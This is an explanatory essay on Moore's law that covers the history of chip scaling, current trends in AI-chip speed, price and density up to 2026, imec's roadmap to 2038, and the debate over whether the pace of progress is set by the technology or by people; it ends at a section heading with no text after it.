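# Moore's law: whether chip makers can change its pace, and how planners use it to judge technology risk

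## What Moore's law says

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady interval, which since 1975 has usually been given as two years. It is named after Gordon Moore, who published the trend in 1965 as research director of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. Computing hardware has improved exponentially for about sixty years, and many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI), along with some proposed safety rules, are based on the assumption that this will continue.

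Moore's law is a projection, not a law of physics. Moore drew his line through five data points, and the Computer History Museum describes it as a self-fulfilling prophecy that came to guide executives across the industry. If people keep chips on schedule, some of them may also be able to change the schedule, whether they run companies, governments or a single laboratory. A rule that relies on the high cost of some computation to restrict it will fail once that computation is cheap, so people who plan for dangerous technology need to know when that will happen and whether anyone could delay it. The answers depend on which quantity is doubling, since engineers and forecasters use the name "Moore's law" for several.

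### Transistors, chips and fabs

A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. A voltage on one terminal, the gate, starts or stops a current between two others. Computers combine large numbers of these switches to calculate and store data. Around 1960, most manufacturers still wired transistors, resistors and other components together by hand on circuit boards. An integrated circuit, or chip, carries the components and their wiring on one piece of silicon. Fairchild announced the first silicon chip, which had four transistors, in 1961, and by 1965 it was preparing one with about 64 components, according to lithography engineer Chris Mack's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (IEEE Spectrum, 2015).

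Factories called fabs build chips in layers on thin discs of silicon called wafers. For each layer, a machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and chemical steps then remove or add material along that pattern. The printing step, called lithography, limits how small the parts can be. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which requires expensive machines. Intel's first "high-NA" machine had a reported price of $275 million, according to The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*. The yield is the fraction of chips that work after the fab has cut up the wafer.

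A node is one generation of this manufacturing technology. In the classic pattern that the economist Kenneth Flamm describes in *Measuring Moore's Law* (2020), each node made the smallest printable feature 30 percent smaller. A component then took up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so twice as many fitted on the same silicon. Node names such as "7 nm" once gave the length of the transistor's gate but are now only labels. A 7-nanometre transistor has a gate 15 nanometres long, as the journalist Samuel K. Moore reported in *Experts Invent a New Way to Track Semiconductor Technology*.

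### Moore's argument from cost

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) forecast the number of components per chip at which each component costs least. That number can be well below the most that engineers could fit on a chip.

The cost per component has a minimum because adding components to a chip has two opposite effects. The fab spends roughly the same on a small piece of silicon and its package however many components it carries, so at first the cost per component falls almost in inverse proportion to their number. But a more complex chip is also more likely to contain a fatal defect, and past some point the falling yield (the share of chips that work) outweighs the gain from spreading the cost. If a chip costs C to make, holds n components and works with probability Y(n), each working component costs C / (n × Y(n)). If C is $10, for example, ten components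 at a yield of 90 percent cost $1.11 each, fifty at 60 percent cost 33 cents, and two hundred at 10 percent cost 50 cents.

Moore put the real minimum in 1965 at 50 components. Better manufacturing kept moving it upward, by roughly a factor of two each year, and he expected it to reach about 1,000 components by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component. For 1975 he forecast 65,000. (Ten doublings of Fairchild's 64-component chip give 65,536.)

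Many engineers doubted that integrated circuits would ever fill more than a niche. Only 10 to 20 percent of individual transistors had worked in the early years, so if failures were independent, a chip with eight transistors would almost never work. Mack explains in IEEE Spectrum that failures were not independent, because defects take up space and one flaw can destroy several neighbouring transistors. A chip with eight transistors therefore worked about as often as a single transistor. Moore thought that engineering effort alone could raise yields as far as was worth paying for. His forecast also did not require smaller components, since 65,000 of them would fit in about a quarter of a square inch at the dimensions already in use. Flamm points out that Moore had not anticipated the rapid shrinking that people now associate with his law.

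By 1975 Intel was preparing memory chips with some 32,000 components, half the forecast number. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) examined what had produced the trend. Annual doubling since 1959, the year of the first planar transistor (one built flat in the surface of the silicon), implied about a 65,000-fold increase in components per chip. Moore attributed a factor of about 20 to larger chips, a factor of 32 to finer lines, and the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", chiefly the removal of wasted space between components.

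The newest memory chips had almost no wasted space left, so Moore expected at most another factor of four from cleverer design. He suggested that the pace would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. His figures roughly support this, since larger chips and finer lines together had produced about 9.3 doublings in sixteen years, or one every 1.7 years. Intel soon abandoned the type of memory on which he had based the argument because it made too many errors, but microprocessors still kept to about the two-year rate.

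People often quote 18 months instead. According to The Chip Letter, Moore denied ever saying it and attributed the figure to Dave House, an Intel colleague. House reasoned that transistors were becoming faster as well as more numerous, so computer performance would double sooner than the transistor count. Flamm traces the same number to memory chips, whose makers for years quadrupled capacity every three years.

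### The arithmetic of doubling

A half-year difference in the doubling time compounds quickly. A quantity that doubles every T years grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t years. Over ten years, it grows 32-fold if T is two years (five doublings) and about 100-fold if T is 18 months.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.00 times | 1,024 times |
| 18 months | 1.59 times | about 100 times |
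| 2 years | 1.41 times | 32 times |
| 2.6 years | 1.30 times | about 14 times |

Conversely, a quantity that grows by a factor g each year doubles every ln 2 / ln g years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The last row of the table uses g = 1.3, the yearly gain for AI hardware that Rahman (2024) gave in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*. A 30 percent rise in what a dollar buys lowers the price of a fixed computation by only 23 percent, because 1/1.3 is about 0.77.

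### Dennard scaling and its end

House could count on faster transistors because of a second regularity. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by the same factor, κ, and lower its voltage by κ as well. (A MOSFET is the standard type of transistor, in which a thin insulating layer separates the gate from the silicon.)

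The current through the transistor then also falls by a factor of κ. Power is voltage times current, so each circuit's power falls by a factor of κ². Its area falls by the same factor, so the power per unit of chip area stays the same. The switching delay falls by a factor of κ because there is less charge to move. For one node, κ is about 1.4, so the same area of silicon holds twice as many transistors, each switching 1.4 times as fast, with no extra heat. Dennard's team at IBM built transistors at two sizes a factor of five apart and found that their electrical behaviour matched once voltage and current were rescaled by five. The team concluded that even with many more circuits on a chip, "the cooling problem is essentially unchanged".

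They also reported an exception, which is the small current that leaks through a transistor when its gate voltage is below the threshold that turns it on. How steeply this leakage falls as the gate voltage drops depends on temperature, and shrinking the transistor does not change it. The threshold has to come down along with the supply voltage, and every cut multiplies the leakage. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, equated a tenfold spread in leakage with a difference of only about a tenth of a volt in threshold at high operating temperature.

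For a long time this did not matter much, because voltages had started high. Chip makers held the supply at 5 volts until the mid-1990s and then lowered it roughly in step with feature size. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) describes how the decline nearly stopped at the 130-nanometre generation, in the early 2000s. By then, designers had been roughly doubling clock frequency each generation, faster than the transistors were improving. Power density had grown thirtyfold since the mid-1980s, leaving much less room for further increases. At the 90-nanometre generation, with supplies of 1 to 1.2 volts, leakage had become a significant part of total power, and lowering the voltage further would have raised total power for the same performance.

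If the voltage stays fixed, making transistors smaller and faster produces more heat per unit of area. Dennard and colleagues calculated in 2006 that two more generations at a fixed voltage would quadruple the power density. Chip makers could instead accept slower gains in speed and put several processors on one chip. Dennard's group estimated that, with a modest cut in voltage, a chip could run four times as many processors after two generations, each about 32 percent faster, on the same total power. Under the original rule, each would have been twice as fast.

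The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have held for decades without Dennard scaling, because the heat from ever more transistors would eventually have melted the chip. This is persuasive for the years before about 2005. After that, transistor counts kept climbing without Dennard scaling, but the speed of each processor grew much more slowly, so a forecaster can no longer infer processor speed from transistor counts, or the reverse.

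### Four quantities under one name

The number of transistors per chip is the measure closest to what Moore wrote about. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* gives an average of 2,308 transistors per microprocessor in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, which works out to a doubling every 2.03 years. Because that rate is averaged over fifty years, it can hide a slowdown near the end. The count also rises when chips get bigger. An Intel 8080 processor from the mid-1970s measured 20 square millimetres, and Apple's M1 Max measures 425.

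Cost per transistor is the economic side of the law. Flamm calculates it by multiplying the cost of processing a unit area of working silicon by the area one transistor occupies. For decades the cost per area barely changed, because better yields, larger wafers and faster machines offset the rising price of equipment. If it stays constant and each node halves the area per transistor, a new node every three years lowers the cost of a transistor by 21 percent a year, and a new node every two years lowers it by almost 30 percent. Those offsets have weakened, and the last move to larger wafers came around 2002. Mack estimated in 2015 that over the previous decade the cost per area had risen by about 10 percent a year while the area per transistor shrank by 25 percent a year, which still made transistors about 17 percent cheaper each year. By 2025, wafer cost per area was rising faster than density,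 according to the industry analyst G. Dan Hutcheson in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*. If so, chip makers can still double the number of transistors, but shrinking them no longer makes each one cheaper.

Buyers of computation care more about price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys. The usual unit is floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) per dollar. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) adjusts prices for inflation and counts only operations on 32-bit numbers, since chips run faster on less precise ones. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip on which developers train most AI models. Price-performance can improve while transistors stay the same if designers arrange them better for the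 task. It can also stall when demand is high and the seller raises its prices, even if manufacturing costs have fallen.

Energy per operation determines a data centre's electricity bill and how much cooling it needs. Engineers usually state its inverse, FLOP/s per watt. The research institute Epoch AI found in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips had improved by 40 percent a year, doubling about every two years. NVIDIA's H100 chip reached up to 1.4 trillion FLOP/s per watt on 16-bit numbers, or about 0.7 trillionths of a joule per operation.

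Even on one maker's chips, different features improve at very different rates. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues found that the speed of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years from the mid-2000s to 2025, while memory size and the rate at which data moves between memory and processor took more than three years to double.

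## How fast chips have improved up to 2026

Moore's law has slowed on some of these measures but not others. The number of transistors per chip is rising a little more slowly than a doubling every two years, and the density of the newest chips has fallen well behind that pace. The speed of AI chips has grown faster than a doubling every two years, but each new generation costs more and uses more power.

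### Transistors per chip and per square millimetre

The newest counts come from a public database of processors that MIT released on 17 November 2026. It covers GPUs as well as CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run most software. Jonathan Koomey, who studies the environmental effects of computing, and his colleague Zachary Schmidt began the database about five years earlier for a client at Sony PlayStation who wanted to show engineers recent trends. The project later merged with Neil Thompson's work at MIT (Koomey, 2026, *MIT processor database just released*).

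In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026) calculated the geometric mean of CPU transistor counts for each year from 1975 to 2025, so that a single enormous chip could not dominate the average. Koomey then fitted an exponential trend, compared it with a line that doubles every two years, and concluded that Moore's law is "definitely slowing".

*Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), an automated regression on Wikipedia's table of microprocessors, gives a rough estimate of the slowdown. From 1970 to 2026, transistor counts doubled every 2.12 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.05 to 2.20. That is close to Moore's two years, but after fifty years it gives a chip little more than a third of the transistors that doubling every two years would. The doubling time was 2.08 years before the median year of the data and 2.44 after it, so annual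 growth fell from about 40 to 33 percent, though the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.16). The later chips also scatter much more widely around the trend, probably because "microprocessor" now covers very different products. The entries in Wikipedia's table were not chosen to represent the market, so this is weaker evidence than Koomey's, but both suggest that growth in transistor counts has slowed mildly.

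Density growth has slowed more. Wccftech reports that the Belgian research centre imec put the growth of logic density at 50 percent a year from 1998 to 2010, or a doubling every 1.7 years, and described slower growth since. *The pace of progress 4 years later*, a retrospective on a forecast from 2021, found that the densest chips on sale had only about 35 percent more transistors per square millimetre than the leader of 2021, Apple's M1. Doubling every two years would have quadrupled the density over those four years. The comparison somewhat understates progress, because the M1 was ahead of the trend and no chips made with the new 2-nanometre processes had come out yet. But the new processes do little to increase the density of SRAM, the fast memory that takes up much of a processor's area. Intel and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, both promised an increase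 of less than 20 percent.

### Speed, price and power of AI chips

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected data on 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025 and fitted an exponential trend to each feature. They used the maximum speeds listed in NVIDIA's documents, which real programs rarely reach, and launch prices not adjusted for inflation. NVIDIA seldom publishes prices for these chips, so the per-dollar trends leave out about a third of them.

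| NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on 16-bit numbers | 62% | 1.4 years |
| Speed on 32-bit numbers | 51% | 1.7 years |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.3 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 years |
| Launch price | 15% | 5.0 years |
| Power | 4.6% | 15 years |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 41% | 2.0 years |
| 32-bit speed per dollar | 31% | 2.5 years |
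| Memory size per dollar | 9% | 8.0 years |

The best chip of each year improved faster than the average. Its speed on 16-bit numbers rose by 69 percent a year, but its price rose by 23 percent a year and its power use by 8.6 percent. NVIDIA's top model drew 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025. In the heyday of Dennard scaling, CPUs gained speed at a similar rate without such increases in price and power use.

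Newer chips are slower at some kinds of work. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit arithmetic, and the speed of NVIDIA's chips at this peaked with the H100 in 2022 and then fell, because designers gave the space on the chip to the less precise arithmetic that AI uses. No single rate of "GPU progress" therefore applies to all users, since designers choose which work to speed up.

Epoch AI's long-run estimate is lower than the MIT group's figure for 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) states that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. That is growth of about 1.3 times a year, the same rate Rahman gave in 2024. Del Sozzo and colleagues trace the gap to two choices. Epoch AI's studies covered some 170 devices of many kinds, so rarely used chips counted as much as the standard ones. They also tracked Tensor Cores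 separately from a GPU's ordinary circuits. Tensor Cores, which NVIDIA introduced in 2017, multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, the operation that makes up most of the work in AI. The MIT group pooled the two because silicon area used for one is unavailable for the other. Its trend better reflects what buyers of AI chips got, but extending it into the future assumes that designers will find further improvements as large as the Tensor Core.

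Computing power per dollar has recently grown faster than either long-run rate. Epoch AI divided the computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars. The result rose by 49 percent a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 (90 percent confidence interval: 36 to 66 percent), doubling every 1.7 years. This measure weights each chip by the money spent on it, so it changes when buyers switch from one generation to the next. It grew by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as NVIDIA's Blackwell chips took over. These data cover only three years and one such switch, so the long-run growth factor of 1.3 a year remains the safer assumption for planning a decade ahead, though 1.5 is a serious possibility.

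### Why NVIDIA's own figures look faster

In 2024 NVIDIA reported that its chips' AI performance had grown a thousandfold in eight years. That is 138 percent a year, or a doubling every ten months. People call this trend Huang's law, after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

The comparison starts with the P100 of 2016, at 19 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and ends with the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise but need smaller circuits. Halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, so the move from 16 bits to 4 accounts for about a factor of four. The B200's figure also depends on sparsity, a feature that doubles the nominal speed when at least two of every four numbers in the data are zero. Without these two factors, the gain is about 130-fold, or 84 percent a year, still above the MIT group's 62 percent, mainly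 because the comparison begins just before the first Tensor Cores.

AI developers benefit from lower precision because they have learned to make their models work with it. But a forecast that assumes this gain will continue is misleading, because the number of bits cannot keep halving. Epoch AI notes that the common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, leaving little or no room for further reductions.

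The MIT group's own 16-bit trend has a milder version of the same flaw. NVIDIA's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the group used 32-bit speeds for the earlier years, and part of the growth comes from switching to 16-bit. The 32-bit trend is more consistent, although since 2020 it has included speeds for a shortened format, TF32, as if they were full 32-bit speeds. Epoch AI's quarterly series largely avoids the problem by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits per operation.

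### What produces the gains now

Smaller transistors have not been the largest source of improvement in AI chips. The introduction of 16-bit hardware in 2016 and Tensor Cores in 2017 made 16-bit arithmetic about ten times faster, mostly by using the available transistors differently.

Packaging has also contributed to the improvement. NVIDIA's chips had grown close to the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so the company built the Blackwell generation from two pieces of silicon joined by a fast connection. The MIT group counts the pair as one GPU, so part of the recent growth per chip comes from putting more silicon into each product, which raises speed without making any transistor smaller or cheaper.

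The same packaging places high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips, beside the processor. When NVIDIA adopted it in 2016, its fastest data-centre GPU could move 732 gigabytes per second to and from memory, against 333 for the best model of the previous generation. Since then, processing speed has still grown faster than memory bandwidth. The number of operations on 16-bit numbers that a chip can perform in the time it takes to fetch one byte has grown by about a third each year, so programs that need a lot of data leave more and more of the processor idle.

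Larger systems can make up for some of this. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports an index of how well hardware runs AI agents, which includes memory and the links between chips as well as raw speed. On that index, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. For that year at least, the trend in peak speed understated the growth in capacity to run AI agents.

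Higher spending explains most of the rest of the growth. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power each year, spending has to grow by a factor of about 1.7 to make up the difference. Epoch AI's sales data roughly agree: buyers spent about $39 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2024 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. A forecaster who attributes all of the 2.5-fold growth to better chips will overestimate how fast computing gets cheaper for someone with a fixed budget.

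### Transistor costs and the shortages of 2026

For more than a decade, new nodes have been bringing smaller gains in power and performance while their costs rise, according to an interview with imec vice-president Julien Ryckaert in *CMOS goes 3D* (van Gerven, 2024). This fits Hutcheson's evidence that shrinking a transistor no longer makes it cheaper.

The effect on the price of AI computing has been small so far, because transistors make up little of that price. Epoch AI estimates that the components of all AI chips cost about $52 billion in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and that processor silicon, the part Moore's law describes, was only 13 to 14 percent of the total. Epoch AI's sales data show that buyers paid about $196 billion for AI chips in 2025. If the two datasets cover roughly the same chips, processor silicon came to less than 4 percent of what buyers paid. Most of the rest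 went to the designers' margins and to memory. A price cut by NVIDIA could therefore lower the price of computing more than a new node would. Google, which pays its manufacturing partners rather than NVIDIA, already gets about two and a half times the average performance per dollar from one of its chips.

Memory costs have grown more than those of any other component. HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks it was perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production late that year. Demand from AI also raised memory prices for makers of phones, cars and game consoles. Packaging capacity was also short. According to williamdavid's *The AI Hardware Primer*, TSMC had sold all its capacity for joining processors to HBM through 2027, and its chief executive said the shortage was limiting customers' growth.

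It is still unclear whether these shortages made computing more expensive in 2026. Epoch AI's price-performance series stops at the end of 2025, and it lists most chips at one price for their whole time on the market, so it would not show a later increase. Supply still grew despite the shortages. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. But sellers of scarce chips have little reason to lower prices, so a forecast of cheaper computing for 2027 should allow for a year or two in which better hardware mostly raises sellers' profit margins.

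### imec's roadmap to 2038

In May 2026 imec published a new roadmap, a schedule of what chip technology should achieve and when. It runs from today's N2 node (the "2-nanometre" generation) to A3 in 2038 and A2 around 2041, where A stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre. Besides these labels, the roadmap gives two physical dimensions, the distance between neighbouring transistor gates and the height of a standard cell, the small block of transistors from which designers assemble a processor. The gate distance largely determines the cell's width, so multiplying the two dimensions gives a rough measure of the area a cell needs. The figures below come from Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) and TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026).

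| Node | Expected year | Gate spacing | Cell height | Relative cell area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1.00 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 0.82 |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 0.42 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 0.31 |

On these numbers, logic becomes a little over three times as dense in twelve years, doubling about every seven years. Doubling every two years, as in the classic form of Moore's law, would make it 64 times as dense. Even if imec's members meet every date, that pace will not return before 2038.

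Gate spacing hardly changes after about 2030, so nearly all of the gain has to come from shorter cells, mainly through the complementary field-effect transistor (CFET). A CFET stacks the two types of transistor that every cell needs instead of placing them side by side. imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* projects their use from the A7 node, which Always Be Curious places in the early 2030s. TrendForce treats that date as uncertain because A7 has the same gate spacing as the node before it. TSMC has built a test circuit with about 1,000 of these transistors, but a product has billions. The final step to A3 may also need a more advanced type of EUV machine than the high-NA generation, which Intel has only recently installed.

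The cell figures don't account for stacking whole layers of circuits, which imec expects designers to do after 2030. Only the densest logic would use the newest node, while memory and power circuits would use cheaper ones. The number of transistors in a package could then grow faster than density. Each layer adds manufacturing cost and heat, so stacking is more likely to keep transistor counts growing than to make the cost per transistor fall again.

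Roadmaps like this have slipped before. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, another industry schedule, once listed wires with a half-pitch (half the distance from one wire to the next) of 8 nanometres for 2028. According to *The pace of progress 4 years later*, it now lists them for 2033.

### Physical limits and earlier predictions of the end

The laws of physics allow far more improvement than the roadmaps plan for. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *MIT Technology Review* estimated that today's chips operate a little less than six orders of magnitude above this limit, according to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). If energy efficiency kept improving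 by 40 percent a year, a millionfold improvement would take about 41 years. Reversible logic, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle go below the limit. The theoretical limit on computing speed is roughly 35 orders of magnitude away.

These distances are little help in predicting the next twenty years, because chip makers run into leakage, heat, wire width and the price of lithography machines long before they reach Landauer's minimum. The limits do rule out the argument that progress must stop soon because physics forbids any more.

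People have doubted the trend since the 1960s and have often announced its end. By 2021 NVIDIA's Jensen Huang was saying that Moore's law "has finished", and he was still calling it dead four years later, while the number of transistors on NVIDIA's chips kept rising. Huang has an interest in the claim, since NVIDIA designs chips and leaves TSMC to shrink the transistors.

Many warnings were right about a particular method but wrong about what would follow. Voltage scaling stopped in the early 2000s, and designers responded by putting more processors on each chip. When EUV machines were years late, manufacturers used older machines to print fine patterns in several passes. The five-year slip in the International Roadmap has a similar explanation. Moving the power wires to the back of the chip makes cells smaller without finer printing, which reduces the need for closely spaced wires.

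This record is a good reason to distrust any forecast that names the year in which progress will stop, but a weaker reason to expect the old pace to continue. *The pace of progress 4 years later* revisits its author's 2021 argument that the alarms were exaggerated. The author now thought the evidence favoured the view that Moore's law was in trouble, and admitted underestimating how badly SRAM would stall. The author had also been reassured by the number of candidate technologies for each problem, but now thought that having ten candidates helps less than it seems to, because new nanotechnologies so rarely succeed.

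DRAM, the main memory of computers, may be the best guide to what a slowdown looks like. Its density once grew about as fast as that of logic, but growth then slowed abruptly to a doubling roughly every ten years. Density has kept growing at that rate, which is somewhat faster than the 2021 forecast.

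## The view that the technology sets the pace

DRAM slowed down before logic did, although its makers used much the same machines and had the same commercial reasons to keep going. One explanation is that every technology improves at its own pace, which the people doing the work do not choose. The writer Kevin Kelly argued for this view at length in 2009, in The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*. Moore and Carver Mead, the engineer who named the law, thought people's belief in the trend kept it going. Kelly answered that the improvement originates in the technology and would appear in any society that learned to make microchips, even one under Soviet rule.

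### Kelly's argument

Fifty years of chip data form a nearly straight line on a logarithmic chart. Kelly calls this progress "eerily mechanical" and doubts that a market of ruthless, uncoordinated competitors could produce anything so regular by itself.

Other exponential trends ran for years before anyone noticed them, so nobody could have been trying to fulfil them. The density of magnetic disks began to grow exponentially in 1956, almost a decade before Moore's article. About fifty years passed before the trend was named Kryder's law, after Mark Kryder of the disk maker Seagate. When the biophysicist Rob Carlson first published curves for the cost of reading and synthesising DNA, reviewers objected that they knew of no evidence for an exponential fall. Kelly asked both men whether their trends were by-products of cheaper computers. Carlson mostly credited new methods, cheaper chemicals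 and running more reactions in parallel. Kryder thought disks could keep improving even if chips stopped.

The disk example is weaker than it looks, because IBM dominated that business for decades and chose a rate of improvement that suited its profits. The trend had no name, but it still followed a company's plan. The DNA example does not have this problem, though it covered only about a decade.

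Kelly also argues that believing in rapid progress is not enough to produce it. Investors and customers would have gained billions from solar panels or batteries that doubled in performance every two years, yet neither had improved nearly that fast. Chip making depends on chemistry just as batteries do, although people often cited the limits of chemistry to explain why batteries lagged.

Finally, technologies with the same investors and the same kind of engineers improved at different speeds. In Kelly's data, processor power doubled every 21 months and the density of memory chips every 16. Over ten years, processor power would grow about 50-fold and memory density about 180-fold. Kelly attributes the gap to something intrinsic to each technology. All of his fast examples involve making things smaller, which needs little energy. Aeroplanes and skyscrapers need more energy as they grow, and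 neither improves exponentially. However, DRAM density now grows far more slowly than it did in Kelly's data, so if a technology has an intrinsic pace, that pace can change greatly as the technology matures.

### How straight the line is

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the Finnish computer scientist Ilkka Tuomi checked the trend against Intel's product lists. Transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade of microprocessors, every 33 months after the 80386 processor of the 1980s, and every 54 months from the Pentium to the Pentium II. Around 2000 they rose sharply again, largely because Intel moved cache memory, which packs transistors more tightly than logic does, from separate chips onto the processor.

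Prices fell just as unevenly. The quality-adjusted price of a desktop computer halved about every 50 months from 1976 to 1989, every 28 months in the early 1990s and every 24 months in the late 1990s. A different statistical method gave a halving time of 53 months for roughly the same late-1990s period.

By Tuomi's own figures, Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971 and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, so the count doubled every 2.04 years on average. Tuomi's conclusion that Moore's law had never been valid therefore goes too far. The data do refute the popular version of the law, in which the count doubles every 18 months, because the Pentium 4 would then have had about 1.4 billion transistors. They also refute Kelly's claim that chips improved at a constant speed for fifty years.

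Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, took the densest Fairchild or Intel chip of each year from 1959 to 2013 and found six waves of growth. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold within about six years and then hardly grew for three years or more. This model fitted the data better than exponential growth with one change of rate, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. Some of the steps probably reflect Intel's release schedule, since a company sells new designs at intervals, and the procedure for finding waves favoured plateaus. Density across the whole industry may have risen more smoothly. But pauses of this length are hard to see on a chart that covers many factors of ten, and much of the regularity that impressed Kelly comes from the scale of the chart.

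Tuomi also explained differently why chips improved so fast. Chip makers repeatedly ran out of customers, and inventions from outside the industry, such as personal computers in the mid-1980s and the World Wide Web a decade later, created new demand. In the slump of 1984–85, demand was about a third of what customers had forecast, and Intel cut a third of its workforce. On this account, the pace depended on new uses for chips, which the properties of silicon don't guarantee.

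### Five kinds of machine on one curve

The inventor Ray Kurzweil published a reply to Tuomi. He regarded Moore's law as one part of a much longer trend, so his position did not depend on Intel's transistor counts. He estimated how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy from 1900 onwards. The number grew exponentially for 109 years, as computing moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Kelly uses this result as evidence that the trend is older than any industry plan.

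Kurzweil calls his explanation the law of accelerating returns. He wrote in Edge's *WHAT'S YOUR LAW?* (2004) that innovators try to improve things by multiples, and that technology builds on itself, since engineers use today's computers to design the next ones. When one kind of machine nears its limits, the pressure to find another increases. In Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, part of a debate with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, Kurzweil gives the example of vacuum tubes, which transistors replaced when engineers could not shrink the tubes any further without losing the vacuum. He expected three-dimensional chips to come next.

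This defence makes Tuomi's transistor counts largely irrelevant, but it still has to fit the price data. A halving time that shortened from 50 months to 24 fits a law of accelerating returns quite well, but Epoch AI's long-run doubling time of 2.5 years for AI chips does not.

Lanier (2001), in *Postscript Re*, asked whether such curves are a game of connect-the-dots with an arbitrary selection of milestones. Choosing the best machine of each period as a milestone does not require hindsight, since a buyer in 1950 could also have compared prices. This choice guarantees only that the curve never falls, not that it rises evenly. Hindsight matters more in the choice of what to plot. Kelly searched for examples of exponential progress and acknowledges that most technical progress is neither exponential nor steady. Among thousands of quantities, a few would stay near a straight line for a long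 time by chance.

Kelly's opening example shows the risk. In 1953, US Air Force researchers plotted the speed of the fastest aircraft since the Wright brothers, and their curve predicted orbital speed in four years. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, on schedule. But the curve held only because rockets took over from aeroplanes. Nothing comparable has replaced rockets since, so anyone who extended the curve from 1957 would have wrongly expected ever faster vehicles.

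The economist Arnold Kling objected that Kurzweil's forecast lists technologies that might replace the flat chip but gives no reason why they should improve at the old rate. A trend fitted to past data is least reliable when the process behind it changes. Kelly avoids this problem only by letting the measure change too. When one quantity stops growing, people start plotting another, so Moore's law, "redefined", never ends. No evidence could count against that version, and it is useless for predicting the price of any particular computation.

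*Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* (van Gerven, 2023) describes a more testable version of this view, held by Walden Rhines, a former chief executive of the design-software company Mentor Graphics. Rhines plots the cost of a switch against the total number of switches ever made rather than the date. From vacuum tubes to chips, the cost has fallen by a fixed percentage each time that total doubled, a pattern called a learning curve. Rhines regards further reductions as inevitable. But on a learning curve the cost falls only as fast as production accumulates, so anything that reduces demand for chips slows the fall.

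### Solar panels after 2009

Kelly wrote that solar panels had become steadily cheaper for two decades, "but not exponentially". In the ten years after the essay appeared, the price of solar modules fell by roughly 90 percent, halving about every three years. The claim was doubtful even for the earlier period. Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, used performance data from 1976 to 2013 for 27 technologies, including solar panels and batteries. All 27 had improved exponentially, at rates between 3 and 65 percent a year.

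So the exponential pattern is far more common than Kelly thought, and chips stand out for their speed. Part of the argument about belief still holds, because if expectations alone set the rate, battery makers could have adopted a two-year doubling and met it. But solar prices fell as manufacturers expanded their output enormously, so it is hard to treat the rate as a fixed property of the material.

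### A model of why some designs improve faster

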